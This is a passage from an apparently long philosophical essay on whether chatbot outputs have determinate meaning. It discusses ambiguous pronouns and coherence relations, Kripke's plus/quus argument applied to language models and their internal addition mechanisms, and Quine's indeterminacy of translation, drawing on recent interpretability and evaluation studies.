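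A user can ask a chatbot what it meant by a sentence it wrote, but an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with the answer. The researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. Every run that reached this point had the same transcript, and therefore the same internal state, so nothing in the model differed between a run where it had "chosen" one option and a run where it had "chosen" another. If the model later named an option, that didn't show it had chosen that option earlier. But once a choice was in the conversation's history, the model could recover it.

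Similarly, a chatbot that says "I meant the animal" may have selected the animal only when the user asked. The comparison isn't exact, because the text before the word "bat" may already have favoured one sense, whereas nothing favoured any of the ten options in one run more than in another. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" also suggests that a model's later answer about its own words can depend on its earlier internal states. The chatbot's answer is therefore some evidence about the original sentence, but much weaker evidence than a person's answer would be.

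### The user's question

Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow in passing that a chatbot's "tall" may have a definite comparison if the output is "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt. This exception covers a lot of chatbot output, because most of it responds to somebody. If a user writes that Malik is five and asks whether he is tall for his age, the reply "Malik is quite tall" takes its comparison from the question. If she asks what animal is making a noise at her window and the chatbot replies "a bat", the sense of "bat" is also clear from the question.

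But a question alone can't determine how to read the reply, since the reply may fail to address it. If someone asks what bats eat and the chatbot replies that a bat is usually made of willow, the reply is about cricket bats. Some requests also don't help resolve an ambiguity. A user who asks for a two-sentence story about Sita and Maya has given no hint about who is wearing whose glasses.

A user's words can also leave their purpose unclear. Suppose a teacher planning a cricket practice asks, "Are bats allowed in the hall?", and the chatbot answers that they are. Someone who saw only the screen couldn't tell whether the answer was about cricket bats or the animals, but the teacher knows which she asked about. A model may pick up a purpose that the message doesn't state. In one model Kwon tested, the probe for what users wanted did much better on unfamiliar phrasings than a program that used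 only which words a message contained. But some models didn't act on what they had picked up, so a model's answer doesn't always fit its reading of the question.

### Rules of discourse

Stone and Stojnić think that linguistic rules determine what pronouns refer to, for people and chatbots alike. Their account starts from the connections between sentences, which linguists call coherence relations. "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there" conveys why John made the trip, although no word in it means "because". This relation is called Explanation. If the second sentence is "He likes spinach", readers look for the same kind of connection and can't find one.

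Coherence relations affect what pronouns refer to. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" has two readings. If the relation is Result, Liz poked Phil because he tickled Stanley. If the relation is Parallel, the sentence compares what Phil and Liz each did, and "him" refers to Stanley, the object of the first clause, because "him" is the object of the second.

Stone and Stojnić explain this with the philosopher David Lewis's idea that a conversation has a running record of whatever later words may depend on. The record includes a list of the people and things that a pronoun could refer to, in order of prominence. The order changes word by word. Grammatical position, stress, pointing gestures and coherence relations all affect it, but the speaker's intentions do not. A pronoun refers to the most prominent candidate that fits its meaning, so "she" refers to the highest-ranked female. In the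 sentence about Phil, Result makes Phil the most prominent candidate when "him" occurs, while Parallel makes it Stanley.

Stone and Stojnić argue that coherence is more than a clue to what the speaker intended. The observations so far don't show this, because a speaker who wants to compare two things that people did to Stanley will naturally mean Stanley by "him". Stone and Stojnić support their claim with an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Kehler reported that people find this sentence odd, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her" by mistake. If hearers were only working out what the speaker probably meant, they should choose Thatcher at once, because she is the only woman in the sentence and the subject of the first clause, and choosing her makes good sense of it.

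Stone and Stojnić conclude that Parallel requires a pronoun in object position to refer to the object of the previous clause, whatever the speaker had in mind. They say that the sentence sounds like a mistake even if the speaker immediately explains that she meant Thatcher. They add that the rule is arbitrary, as conventions usually are, because nothing about comparing two events requires it.

The rule must be stricter than Stone and Stojnić's summary. If "her" referred to the highest-ranked woman, it would refer to Thatcher rather than Reagan, and the sentence would sound fine. So Parallel must require a referent from the object position, not just make that referent more prominent. They leave the formal details to earlier work.

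The sense of a mistake may also have another explanation. "The horse raced past the barn fell" is grammatical and can mean that the horse that somebody raced past the barn fell, but many readers can't find this reading. This is because of how people process sentences, not because a rule excludes the reading. The Thatcher sentence might be similar. Stone and Stojnić can reply that explaining the reading usually helps with the horse sentence, whereas they find that it doesn't help with the Thatcher sentence. But this evidence consists of judgements about what sounds odd, and readers may not all agree.

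If the speaker stresses "her", the pronoun can refer to Thatcher, though Stone and Stojnić argue that the same comparison then no longer connects the two clauses. Chatbots seldom mark stress in writing, so a reader often has to decide which word to stress before applying the rule.

Their account partly explains how we read the sentence with the glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye observe that "she" easily refers to Sita if we know that Sita needs her red glasses to see things at a distance. The second sentence then explains how she could see Maya. Without that background, we are more likely to read it as describing what Sita saw, with "she" referring to Maya.

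Stojnić has argued that similar rules apply to context-sensitive expressions in general. If an output contains "Most boys of five are under 110 centimetres" followed by "Malik is quite tall", the first sentence supplies the comparison. The bat and briefcase examples need a different treatment. On Stone and Stojnić's view, the two senses of "bat" belong to different words, like the two words spelled "racket", so the reading depends on which word the model selected. The briefcase example is two sentences with the same spelling, and we can't tell from prominence which one the model produced.

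### What selects the coherence relation

Stone and Stojnić treat the sentence about Phil in the same way. They say it is ambiguous between two logical forms, which represent a sentence's structure, including its coherence relations. Each form determines who "him" refers to. But the two forms are spelled the same, so we still need to know which one the model produced.

Sometimes other words show which relation is meant. "And so Liz poked him" indicates Result, and "and Liz poked him too" indicates Parallel. Without such words, readers use what they know about tickling and revenge, along with habits learned from other sentences. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) describes two of these habits. After a sentence in which John praises Bill, people are more likely to mention Bill next, because praise suggests that he did something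 to deserve it. But when the next sentence begins with an ambiguous pronoun, readers also consider why the writer used one, and they favour the subject, John, more than the first habit would lead us to expect.

Bayes's rule shows how the two habits can combine. Suppose that after "John praised Bill", writers mention Bill next 70% of the time and John 30%. Suppose also that they use "he" for John in 80% of the cases where they mention him, and for Bill in 40%. These figures are invented. The probability that "he" is John is then

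(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46

The pronoun has raised the probability of John from 30% to 46%, although Bill is still slightly more likely.

For a human writer, this calculation is evidence about which person the writer meant, and the writer may have meant the less likely one. If nothing in a chatbot selected either man, the calculation still shows how readers will probably take the sentence, but there is no further fact about which man was meant.

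Stone and Stojnić could reply that the process producing a sentence selects its logical form, just as they think it selects the words. Their account would then depend on what happened inside the producer, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye's does. The two sides would still disagree about whether the state that selects the logical form has to be an intention to communicate, but both would need to know whether a model has any internal state that favours one reading over another.

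### What a reasonable reader would understand

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that readers should interpret a sentence as a reasonable reader would, as with the answer about flying mammals, but they hold that this interpretation gives the sentence only an ersatz meaning.

Their case of the cricket bat in the window counts against this rule for people, since Sita's listeners were reasonable and still misunderstood her. A chatbot without intentions can't be misunderstood in quite the same way, but a similar mistake is possible. Suppose a home security system labels an object in the window as an animal and passes the label to a language model, which outputs "A bat is stuck in the window. Call a wildlife rescue service." The owner looks up and sees a cricket bat. The label and the second sentence both indicate that the first sentence is about an animal, so it is false, even though it would be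 true if it were about sports equipment. A reasonable reader has to consider the whole output and where it came from, not just choose the reading that makes it true.

The reasonable reading also depends on what the reader knows. Someone who has heard about Sita's eyesight will read the sentence about the glasses differently from someone who hasn't. If "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" appears without context, a reasonable reader should say it is ambiguous.

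A second chatbot may not be a good substitute for this reader. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 72 responses from GPT, Claude and Gemini to ambiguous situations involving new romances, teachers and students, workplaces and friendships. The models overwhelmingly settled on an interpretation instead of leaving the situation ambiguous. Someone who asks a chatbot what an unclear sentence means may therefore get a more definite answer than the sentence supports.

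### What a model's internal state can show

Researchers could see what older text-generating programs had selected. *Frege in the (Residual) Stream* (Paperno, 2026) explains that a well-known method from 1995 chose how to describe a thing before producing any words. Neural models seem to skip this step, but Paperno suggests that they still internally represent both the thing and a way of presenting it. If so, a model could produce an ambiguous sentence from an unambiguous internal state.

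Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, tested how models represent ambiguous words by inventing some. They replaced pairs of words in recipes and simple children's stories with single new words. Some pairs were unrelated, such as "structure" and "marmalade", which became "structalade", and others were similar, such as "mango" and "papaya", which became "papango". They then trained small models from scratch on the altered texts. To see whether a model had settled on one sense, they compared its internal state after "This is another structalade, like the other one" with its state after a version that ended with "marmalade" instead.

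In the middle layers, naming marmalade moved the state for "structalade" towards the state for a sentence about marmalade, but naming a mango made almost no difference to the state for "papango". Regneri and colleagues conclude that the models disambiguated words with unrelated senses but left general words unspecific. This would be sensible, because a word that covers both mangoes and papayas doesn't require a choice between them, just as "Maya ate some fruit" is true whichever fruit she ate. However, the sentence meant to settle the sense of "structalade" contained the word "marmalade", which could have moved the state by itself. Regneri and colleagues also accept that mangoes and papayas may be too similar for their measure to tell apart.

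Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, tested ordinary words in three existing models with up to 32 billion parameters. They compared a model's state for a word such as "mouse" in a sentence about a cat with its state for the same word in a sentence about a wireless device. The two states differed most in the middle layers and became more alike in the late ones, although the model's predictions of the next word continued to diverge. They then moved the state from one sentence into the other and checked how many of the ten most likely next words matched those for the sentence it came from. For words with unrelated senses, about 95% matched when they swapped the state in the late layers.

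That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model computes its next word from the final state, so swapping a state near the end of the network nearly replaces the prediction itself. Swaps in the middle layers are better evidence, because the model still had much of its processing left to do, and they gave matches of 66% to 79%. Some of the example sentences are also poorly suited to models that read from left to right. In "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", the model has read the same words when it reaches "bank", so its state there can't depend on which kind of bank it is.

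In both experiments, the researchers supplied the sentences. There is less evidence about outputs, which the model produces itself. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) recorded the state of Llama 3.1-8B wherever it produced the word "glint" in ten texts about its own processing and ten ordinary descriptions. On a scale where 1 means that two states point in the same direction, the average similarity was 0.96 or 0.97 within each group and 0.53 between the groups. This shows that a model's state for a word it has produced can vary greatly with the context. But the study covered one word in one model, and the difference may reflect the subject of the text more than a difference in what "glint" meant.

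*Hidden Commitment* (2026) more closely examines how a model selects a reading. The researchers gave models two documents that supported different answers and looked for an internal signal of which document the model was answering from. They measured how often the signal ranked a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signal scored 0.994 in one model and 0.980 in another. It still followed the document when the researchers reversed their order, and it worked when the two answers had similar wording. In the first model, the signal was much weaker at the end of the prompt and became clear only when the model was about to answer.

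Suppose a bank's chatbot has retrieved the records of two customers called Muhammad, who both have a credit score of 700, and it outputs "Muhammad has a score of 700". The sentence doesn't show which customer it is about, but a measurement of the model's internal state might show which record the model used. Stone and Stojnić could say that this state determined which customer's name the model used. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept the measurement and still deny that the model intended to tell anyone about that customer.

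An internal state may also leave the reading open. Suppose a model has just produced "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him". In one run it continues with "because he had started it", and in another with "and Stanley began to feel outnumbered". If both continuations were likely from the same state, the sentence had no settled reading when the model produced it, much as the model in the other experiment hadn't chosen one of the ten options. The next words can still settle the reading for anyone who reads the whole story.

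Detecting ambiguity is a different task from choosing a reading. In *Trick or Neat* (2025), models did not reliably identify ambiguous sentences when asked, and many tended to answer "yes" whatever the sentence was. Yet probes could often detect the ambiguity from the models' internal states, sometimes with over 90% accuracy. A model can therefore hold information about an ambiguity without using it in its answer.

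### Models that state their interpretation

Developers can avoid some of these problems by training a model to output its interpretation of a request. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, did this with a model of 4 billion parameters. One of their examples is the film database request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers, and the two readings need different database queries. The trained model lists each interpretation with the matching query.

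Saparina and Lapata didn't show the model any correct interpretations in training. They only compared its answers with the known correct ones, using two measures:

Recall = correct answers found / all correct answers

Precision = correct answers found / all answers given

If a request has two correct answers and the model gives both plus a wrong one, its recall is 1 and its precision is 2/3. Training rewarded recall on ambiguous requests, so that the model would find every reading, and precision on clear requests, so that it wouldn't invent extra ones.

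On 131 ambiguous database requests, the trained model found every correct answer 74.1% of the time. The figure was 3.8% for the same model given instructions but no such training, and 18.3% for a much larger model given the same instructions. On 123 ambiguous questions about short passages, the trained model found every answer 61.0% of the time, compared with 45.5% without the training. It still gave many unnecessary answers. When questions about the passages had only one reading, 40.7% of its answers were correct, compared with 40.6% without the training.

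Three people also checked 172 of the model's interpretations against the accompanying answers. They judged that the two matched in 90.0% of cases for the passages and 91.7% for the databases. In the exceptions, the model sometimes produced a reasonable interpretation but followed it with an answer about a different person or a query that didn't match the interpretation.

These experiments concern ambiguous requests, but a stated interpretation also makes the output clearer. If the model writes "Budget applies only to thrillers" above its list of films, the reader can tell which films the list is meant to include. Saparina and Lapata also found that drawing several separate answers from a model did not recover all the readings of a request. So a request may have other readings even if a chatbot interprets it the same way five times.

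### Checking an ambiguous output

A reader who finds an ambiguous sentence in a chatbot's output can make the following checks, starting with the easiest and most reliable:

1. Write out the readings and see whether the difference matters. If Sita and Maya were both wearing their own red glasses, the two most natural readings are both true, and there may be no need to choose.
2. Read the question and the rest of the output. Look for words such as "so" and "too", for a comparison in an earlier sentence, and for later sentences that make sense on only one reading.
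3. Find out what the system relied on. A customer's record, a web page or a label from a camera may show which person or thing the sentence is about.
4. Use general knowledge to rule out readings that make no sense in the conversation, but don't choose a reading just because it would make the sentence true.
5. Ask the chatbot to say the same thing without the ambiguous words. Check the new sentence separately, because it may be clear and true even if the first one was neither.
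6. If the developers can examine the model, ask whether its internal state favoured one reading when it produced the sentence, and whether changing that state changes what follows.
7. If two readings still remain, keep both and decide how to score the sentence without pretending that one of them has won.

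## Whether past use fixes what a model's words mean in new cases

On most of the accounts discussed so far, a chatbot's words get their meaning from how people have used them. But people have used each word only a finite number of times, and chatbots constantly apply words to cases that nobody has discussed. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke presented an argument, drawn from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, that no fact about a person determines how her words apply to new cases. If the argument works, clearing up every ambiguity in an output would still not give it determinate content.

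### Plus and quus

Kripke's main example is addition. Suppose that a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5 if she wants to go on using "+" as she did before. The sceptic suggests that she has always used it for a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

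x quus y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus both give 22 for 12 and 10, and they agree on every other sum a given person has done, so her past answers fit either function.

The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, and asks only what made "+" mean plus when a speaker used it in the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows her a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about her mind and behaviour, so the question isn't how she could know what she meant. If she still couldn't find a fact that made "+" mean plus, the sceptic concludes that there was none, and therefore that nothing makes it mean plus now either.

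She might reply that she learned a general method. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. But she has only ever counted small heaps. The sceptic in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Kripke's Wittgenstein* responds that by "count" she may have meant "quount", an operation that differs from counting for larger heaps. She will also have followed any further instruction she mentions only a finite number of times.

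Kripke set two conditions for a successful answer. The fact that makes "+" mean plus must determine the correct answer to every sum, including sums that nobody will ever do. It must also explain why the woman *should* say 125, not just why she will. Most philosophers accept the first condition. The second is controversial, and critics such as Hattiangadi dispute the idea that meaning by itself determines what we ought to say.

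The argument applies to any word, and to the community as well as to individuals. If we replace 57 with a number larger than any that people have ever added, all of a model's training text fits both plus and the new version of quus, as does everything English speakers have ever done with "plus". A chatbot therefore can't escape the problem by inheriting the word from people. But the argument gives no reason to think that a chatbot's "125" is less determinate in meaning than a mathematician's.

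### A machine that may be broken

The sceptic seems easy to answer in the case of a pocket calculator, because somebody built it to add. Kripke discussed machines in a long footnote to his book and then in lectures in 1984, which Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs from a transcript. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, which compares mental states to the states of a computer running a program.

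A real calculator has limited memory and eventually wears out, so it doesn't give the right answer to every sum. Its actual behavior fits many functions besides addition. Burgess illustrates this with "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers up to some enormous limit and zero after that. We could never tell from the answers of any machine that could exist in our universe whether it was multiplying or nultiplying.

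Kripke's most important point is that malfunctioning is not a physical property of a machine. This is a problem for the natural response that a calculator computes the function it would compute if it never malfunctioned. Suppose that a calculator's carrying mechanism jams, so that it shows 28 for 19 + 19. It is broken as an adding machine but works as a machine for adding without carrying. To call it broken, we have to say which program it is supposed to run. Its designers normally settle that, but if it had fallen from the sky, nothing about the machine itself would settle it.

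Edward Stabler, in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that Kripke's criticism doesn't defeat the usual definition of computing a function, and that one can defend it without arguing in a circle. One possible defense appeals to a machine's parts. If every column of a mechanical adder passes a carry to the next in the same way, a machine with more columns would add longer numbers. Kripke could reply that this defense takes undamaged gears as the standard and assumes that the extra columns would work like the old ones, whereas a machine for multiplying might have had different later columns.

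A language model falls somewhere between the calculator and the machine from the sky. Engineers wrote the program that multiplies the model's tables of numbers, so if a faulty chip changed a digit, the computer would be failing to carry out that program. But a model could answer "5" to 68 + 57 without any such fault. Nobody wrote the procedure by which its weights turn "68 + 57" into "125", so there is no blueprint to show that any step in it is a mistake. The company that built the model does intend it to give customers correct sums, but what counts as correct depends on what people mean by "+", and the sceptic's question applies to people too.

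### Dispositions

Kripke called an answer "straight" if it identifies a fact that the sceptic has missed. The most popular straight answer is that a person means plus if she is disposed to give the sum when someone asks for it. The woman was already disposed to say 125 before anyone asked her.

A model's dispositions are unusually precise, because its weights assign a probability to every possible continuation of every prompt it can process. But it can only process prompts up to a certain length, so it has no disposition to answer longer sums. A function that matches addition up to that limit and gives 5 for every longer sum fits the model's dispositions as well as addition does.

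The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied to this difficulty by pointing out that a glass is disposed to break in endlessly many places where nobody will ever drop it, such as Alpha Centauri. Perhaps a person is similarly disposed to add numbers too long to write down in her lifetime. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas the person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show that she has the potential to be world champion now.

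Engineers can sometimes try the experiment on a model by running the same weights on longer text than it was trained on. The model may produce a correct sum or nonsense. If it produces nonsense, the extended disposition that was supposed to show that the model meant plus would instead show that it meant something else.

Mistakes are also a problem for the view that dispositions determine meaning. If someone regularly forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28, we want to say that he is adding badly. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he means a function for which 28 is the right answer. Counting only what people do in normal conditions, such as when they are sober and rested, doesn't solve the problem, because some sober and rested people forget to carry. We can't call their condition abnormal on the ground that they mean plus and get it wrong, because what they mean is what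 we are trying to explain. The same problem arises for a model. If it gives "125" with a probability of 0.97 and "115" with a probability of 0.03, we might call "115" a slip because it is rare, but for a very long sum the most probable answer may be wrong.

### The training objective

Perhaps a model's "+" means plus because training rewarded correct sums. But in pretraining, the target is whatever came next in the text, and a finite text doesn't rule out every version of quus. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, consider the reply that the training objective is a general formula, so it applies to new text too. They answer that nothing in the formula justifies assuming that new cases will follow the same pattern as old ones.

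Later stages of training can use a program that checks sums, which would reward "125" and penalise "5". But the program also runs on a physical machine that can break down. We would say that it checks for plus because its programmers meant plus. That may be a good reason to judge the model by plus, but it doesn't explain what makes it true that the programmers meant plus.

David Lewis proposed that some meanings are more eligible than others because they are more natural, which would help programmers and models alike. Someone who quadds has to do something different with large numbers than with small ones, unlike someone who adds. Nothing in the woman's mind amounts to an intention to make that change, so on this view she meant plus. Boghossian objects that no obvious sense of "natural" covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Lewis's view also leaves it unclear why people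 generally know what they mean without first working out which function is the most natural.

### An algorithm inside the network

Lewis assumed that nothing in the woman amounted to an intention to switch at 57. Researchers can look inside a language model for something that would make it switch. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes how GPT-J, an open model from 2021, gets from "68 + 57" to "125", though the paper was not written as an answer to Kripke.

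To add two numbers, GPT-J represents each as a point on a helix, a curve that goes round several circles at different speeds as the number increases while moving steadily in one direction. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in the text, copy the two helices to the last position. Later layers combine them into a helix for the sum, and the final layers convert this into an answer. At some layers, a 9-parameter formula for the sum's helix fitted the network's state better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. Two other models also used a helix for the sum.

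Combining positions on a circle means adding angles, which a network can do with multiplication and subtraction:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

On a circle that represents 100 numbers, each number takes up 3.6 degrees, so 68 is at 244.8° and 57 is at 205.2°. Together they make 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, the position of 25. The circle therefore gives only the last two digits of 125. The numbers 25, 125 and 225 all have the same position on it, but they differ in the part of the helix that moves steadily in one direction.

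This is good evidence against the original version of quus. A network that gave 5 whenever a number reached 57 would need some mechanism that responded to 57, and the procedure just described has none. But the procedure doesn't rule out some other functions. Millière and Buckner describe small transformers that researchers trained on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a certain prime, like the hours on a clock. These networks also work by combining rotations. If the prime is 113, the correct answer to 68 + 57 is 12.

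Such a network is a real example of something like quus. Suppose a researcher finds it on an old disk, with no record of its training, and tests it only on sums below 113. She concludes that it adds. When it gives 12 for 68 + 57, she has to decide whether it has made a mistake or was never computing plus. The network performs the same rotations in either case. She could settle the question by finding out what its trainers wanted, as Kripke said about calculators.

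A description of an algorithm also never fits a network perfectly. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) treats such a description as an approximation, and requires each step, as well as the final answers, to match what the network does as closely as possible. Where the two differ, we can say either that the description is wrong or that the network has made an error, and closeness alone doesn't settle which. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers in the field don't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Yaniv Nikankin and others, cited by Barman and colleagues, found that models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than one general algorithm. It would be even harder to say which function the parts of such a network are there to compute.

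### Primitive facts

Some philosophers think the sceptic is wrong to expect an explanation in other terms. They hold that it is simply a fact that the woman means plus, and that this fact doesn't consist in anything about her behaviour or her brain. Kripke thought this view might be impossible to refute but called it desperate. It doesn't explain how a state of a finite mind could settle the answers to infinitely many sums, or how she could be aware of that state so easily.

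If a primitive fact makes the woman's "+" mean plus, examining a network's weights and training won't show whether a similar fact holds for the network. Boghossian, who has some sympathy with the view that meaning is primitive, finds it plausible for thoughts but not for words, which would have to get their meaning from thoughts. In 2024 Hattiangadi used Kripke's ideas to argue that the physical facts don't determine what anyone thinks. Someone who accepts both claims could deny that a chatbot means anything, but couldn't prove it by describing how the chatbot works.

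### Sums longer than any in training

Barman and colleagues use Kripke's argument to criticise how researchers test language models. They argue that success on any finite set of problems, even unfamiliar ones, doesn't show that a model has acquired a rule. They then test whether models keep to a rule as the problems get harder.

In one set of experiments, researchers trained six small models to add and then tested them on longer numbers. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on numbers of up to 30 digits. It answered 98.6% of new sums of that length correctly, but only 13.6% of sums with 31 or 32 digits and 2.3% with 33 or 34. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 20 digits, fell from 76.1% to zero once the numbers exceeded that length. When the researchers gave this model extra information about which digits belonged in the same column, it scored 91.8% within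 the trained range, 72.9% with one or two more digits and 34.2% with three or four.

They tested ten models on 214 word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and paired each problem with a new one that had the same structure but a different story and different numbers. In one pair, the original problem is about Janet, who produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, and the new one is about a laboratory that does much the same with ceramic blanks. The model first had to write a general formula, in this case (a − b − c)d, and then use that formula to solve the new problem.

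| Model | New problem solved directly | New problem solved with own formula | With own formula, extended range of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 of the problems. It then solved 181 of the 191 new problems with the ordinary numbers but only 90 with the extended range, so having the right formula was not enough for it to get the right answer.

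Barman and colleagues also gave models a rule for adding one column at a time and told them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 with 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of the 90 correct answers came after a correct record of the steps.

These results show that some models do well on familiar lengths and formats but much worse just beyond them, and that a correct answer may not come from the procedure a model was told to use. But the experiments tested particular open models, and those on trained length used only small ones. They don't show how the strongest current chatbots would do, especially since a chatbot that can run a calculator program doesn't have to add long numbers itself. Barman and colleagues accept that tools or different training might extend the range.

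The results show much less about meaning. Scoring an answer to a 33-digit sum as wrong assumes that "+" means plus. If a model's own behaviour determined what it meant by "+", the answer would be a correct value of some other function, and accuracy would not have collapsed. A perfect score would not have proved that the model meant plus either, because on any finite test it would also fit some version of quus.

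Barman and colleagues say that the plus and quus problem predicts the sudden drop in accuracy, but Kripke's argument applies equally to a mathematician who never makes a mistake, so it predicts nothing about accuracy. They write mostly about what would justify extending a pattern to new cases, which is closer to a question about evidence than to Kripke's question about what constitutes meaning. They propose teaching models to form general rules and apply them repeatedly, which might well improve accuracy, but a sceptic could still ask what makes the sign in (a − b − c)d mean minus.

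### The community's answer

Kripke's own reply, on Wittgenstein's behalf, was to ask when people are entitled to say that someone means plus, instead of looking for the kind of fact the sceptic demands. They say it of Jones if his answers agree with theirs often enough and his mistakes aren't bizarre. The practice is useful because, for instance, a customer who asks a grocer for five apples needs the grocer to count as she does. Other people can also tell someone that he has made a mistake, whereas for a person who had lived alone since birth, whatever seemed right to him would be right.

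Blackburn objected that a community's dispositions are finite too. If everyone's answers fit both plus and some version of quus, their agreement doesn't determine which one they mean. Crispin Wright (1984) accepts that a community can supply a thinner notion of correctness, but holds that it does no better than an individual at establishing an objective meaning that settles every case in advance. The thinner notion is enough to score almost any sum a chatbot will output. People can check 68 + 57 in several ways and all agree that 5 is wrong.

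Barman and colleagues point out that other people keep correcting a speaker, whereas a test only compares a model's answers with a fixed list of right ones. Outside such tests, however, users tell chatbots every day that their answers are wrong, and developers use people's judgements in training. The philosopher Reto Gubelmann argues that this kind of training brings models into a practice governed by norms, so that their words have meaning through use.

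*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that people can use something within a practice even if that thing doesn't take part in the practice. It says that taking part requires a speaker to give and ask for reasons, make commitments and accept responsibility for them, and that a reward signal only superficially resembles a reason. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, similarly argues that models conform to regularities without responding to norms. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, holds that only the human side enforces correctness. He thinks more capable models wouldn't change this, because what counts is a speaker's position among people who can challenge and sanction one another. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system that position.

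However, signals can develop a regular, publicly checkable use without people correcting each use. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes software agents that began with no language and developed their own signals while training on a shared task. Each signal came to have a regular use, although nobody had stated a rule, and the task reward separated successful uses from unsuccessful ones. As with the calculator, a sceptic could still ask which of the many rules that fit the signals the agents were following.

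Whether a chatbot takes part in the community's practice matters little to someone judging its output. A teacher marks a five-year-old's sums right or wrong before the child can defend them or take responsibility for them, and a shopkeeper throws away a calculator that shows 28 for 19 + 19. Both judge by what the community means by "+". A chatbot's answer of "125" can be right by that standard even if the chatbot is only held to it. But whether the chatbot *follows* the rule, or can be blamed for breaking it, may depend on whether it takes part.

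The standard for correct use may not stay entirely human. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that if meaning depends on what a community does, a technology that becomes part of the community's practices can change that meaning. Children who learn arithmetic from chatbots, and clerks who use chatbots to check their figures, already rely on a machine for some corrections. This is unlikely to change what "+" means, because there are many other ways to check a sum.

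Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that a chatbot held to our standard has only ersatz meaning. On this view, its words count as meaning plus because readers treat them that way. But on Kripke's solution, there is no deeper fact behind Jones's words either. Other people are entitled to say that he means plus because his answers agree with theirs, and a chatbot's answers can agree with theirs too. Anyone who accepts this solution and still holds that Jones's "+" has real meaning and a chatbot's doesn't has to find the difference in what Jones does as a member of the community, such as correcting others and answering for his own mistakes.

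## Whether many incompatible interpretations fit equally well

Kripke's sceptic asks how a word applies to cases that nobody has met yet. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that even if everybody agreed which sentences are true, many incompatible accounts of what the words refer to would fit those sentences equally well, and no fact would make one account correct. If he was right, a chatbot's sentence about Madrid could be true even though no fact determines whether "Madrid" refers to Madrid.

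### Gavagai

Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "Gavagai". She guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". Once she works out the words for yes and no, she can test the guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker says yes to another rabbit and no to an owl. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine held that she has no other evidence, because there is nothing more to meaning than what people's observable behaviour reveals.

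But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so a second linguist could translate "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" and fit the speaker's answers just as well. The linguists can't settle the matter by pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because they first have to translate the speaker's expression for "is the same as". If it means "is part of the same rabbit as", he would say yes even if he were talking about parts. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to improve on this test, but Quine's defenders reply that linguists can always compensate by changing how they translate other words, even if the result is very odd.

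Quine called this the inscrutability of reference. It affects only the parts of the sentence, since the speaker has said something true on either translation. The indeterminacy of translation is the stronger claim that whole sentences have equally good translations that differ in meaning and perhaps in whether they are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* reports that Quine thought he had a "trivial proof" of the inscrutability of reference but came to call the indeterminacy of translation a "conjecture".

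Quine's main argument for the conjecture was that two theories of the world can agree about everything observable and differ about the rest, so a translator could attribute either theory to the speaker. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that the evidence in every science fits more than one theory, and we don't conclude that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that even all the physical facts would not settle which translation is correct. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a translation must also preserve the connections that make someone who accepts one sentence likely to accept another. It is unclear whether two translations could preserve all these connections and still disagree about what whole sentences say.

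### Three cities

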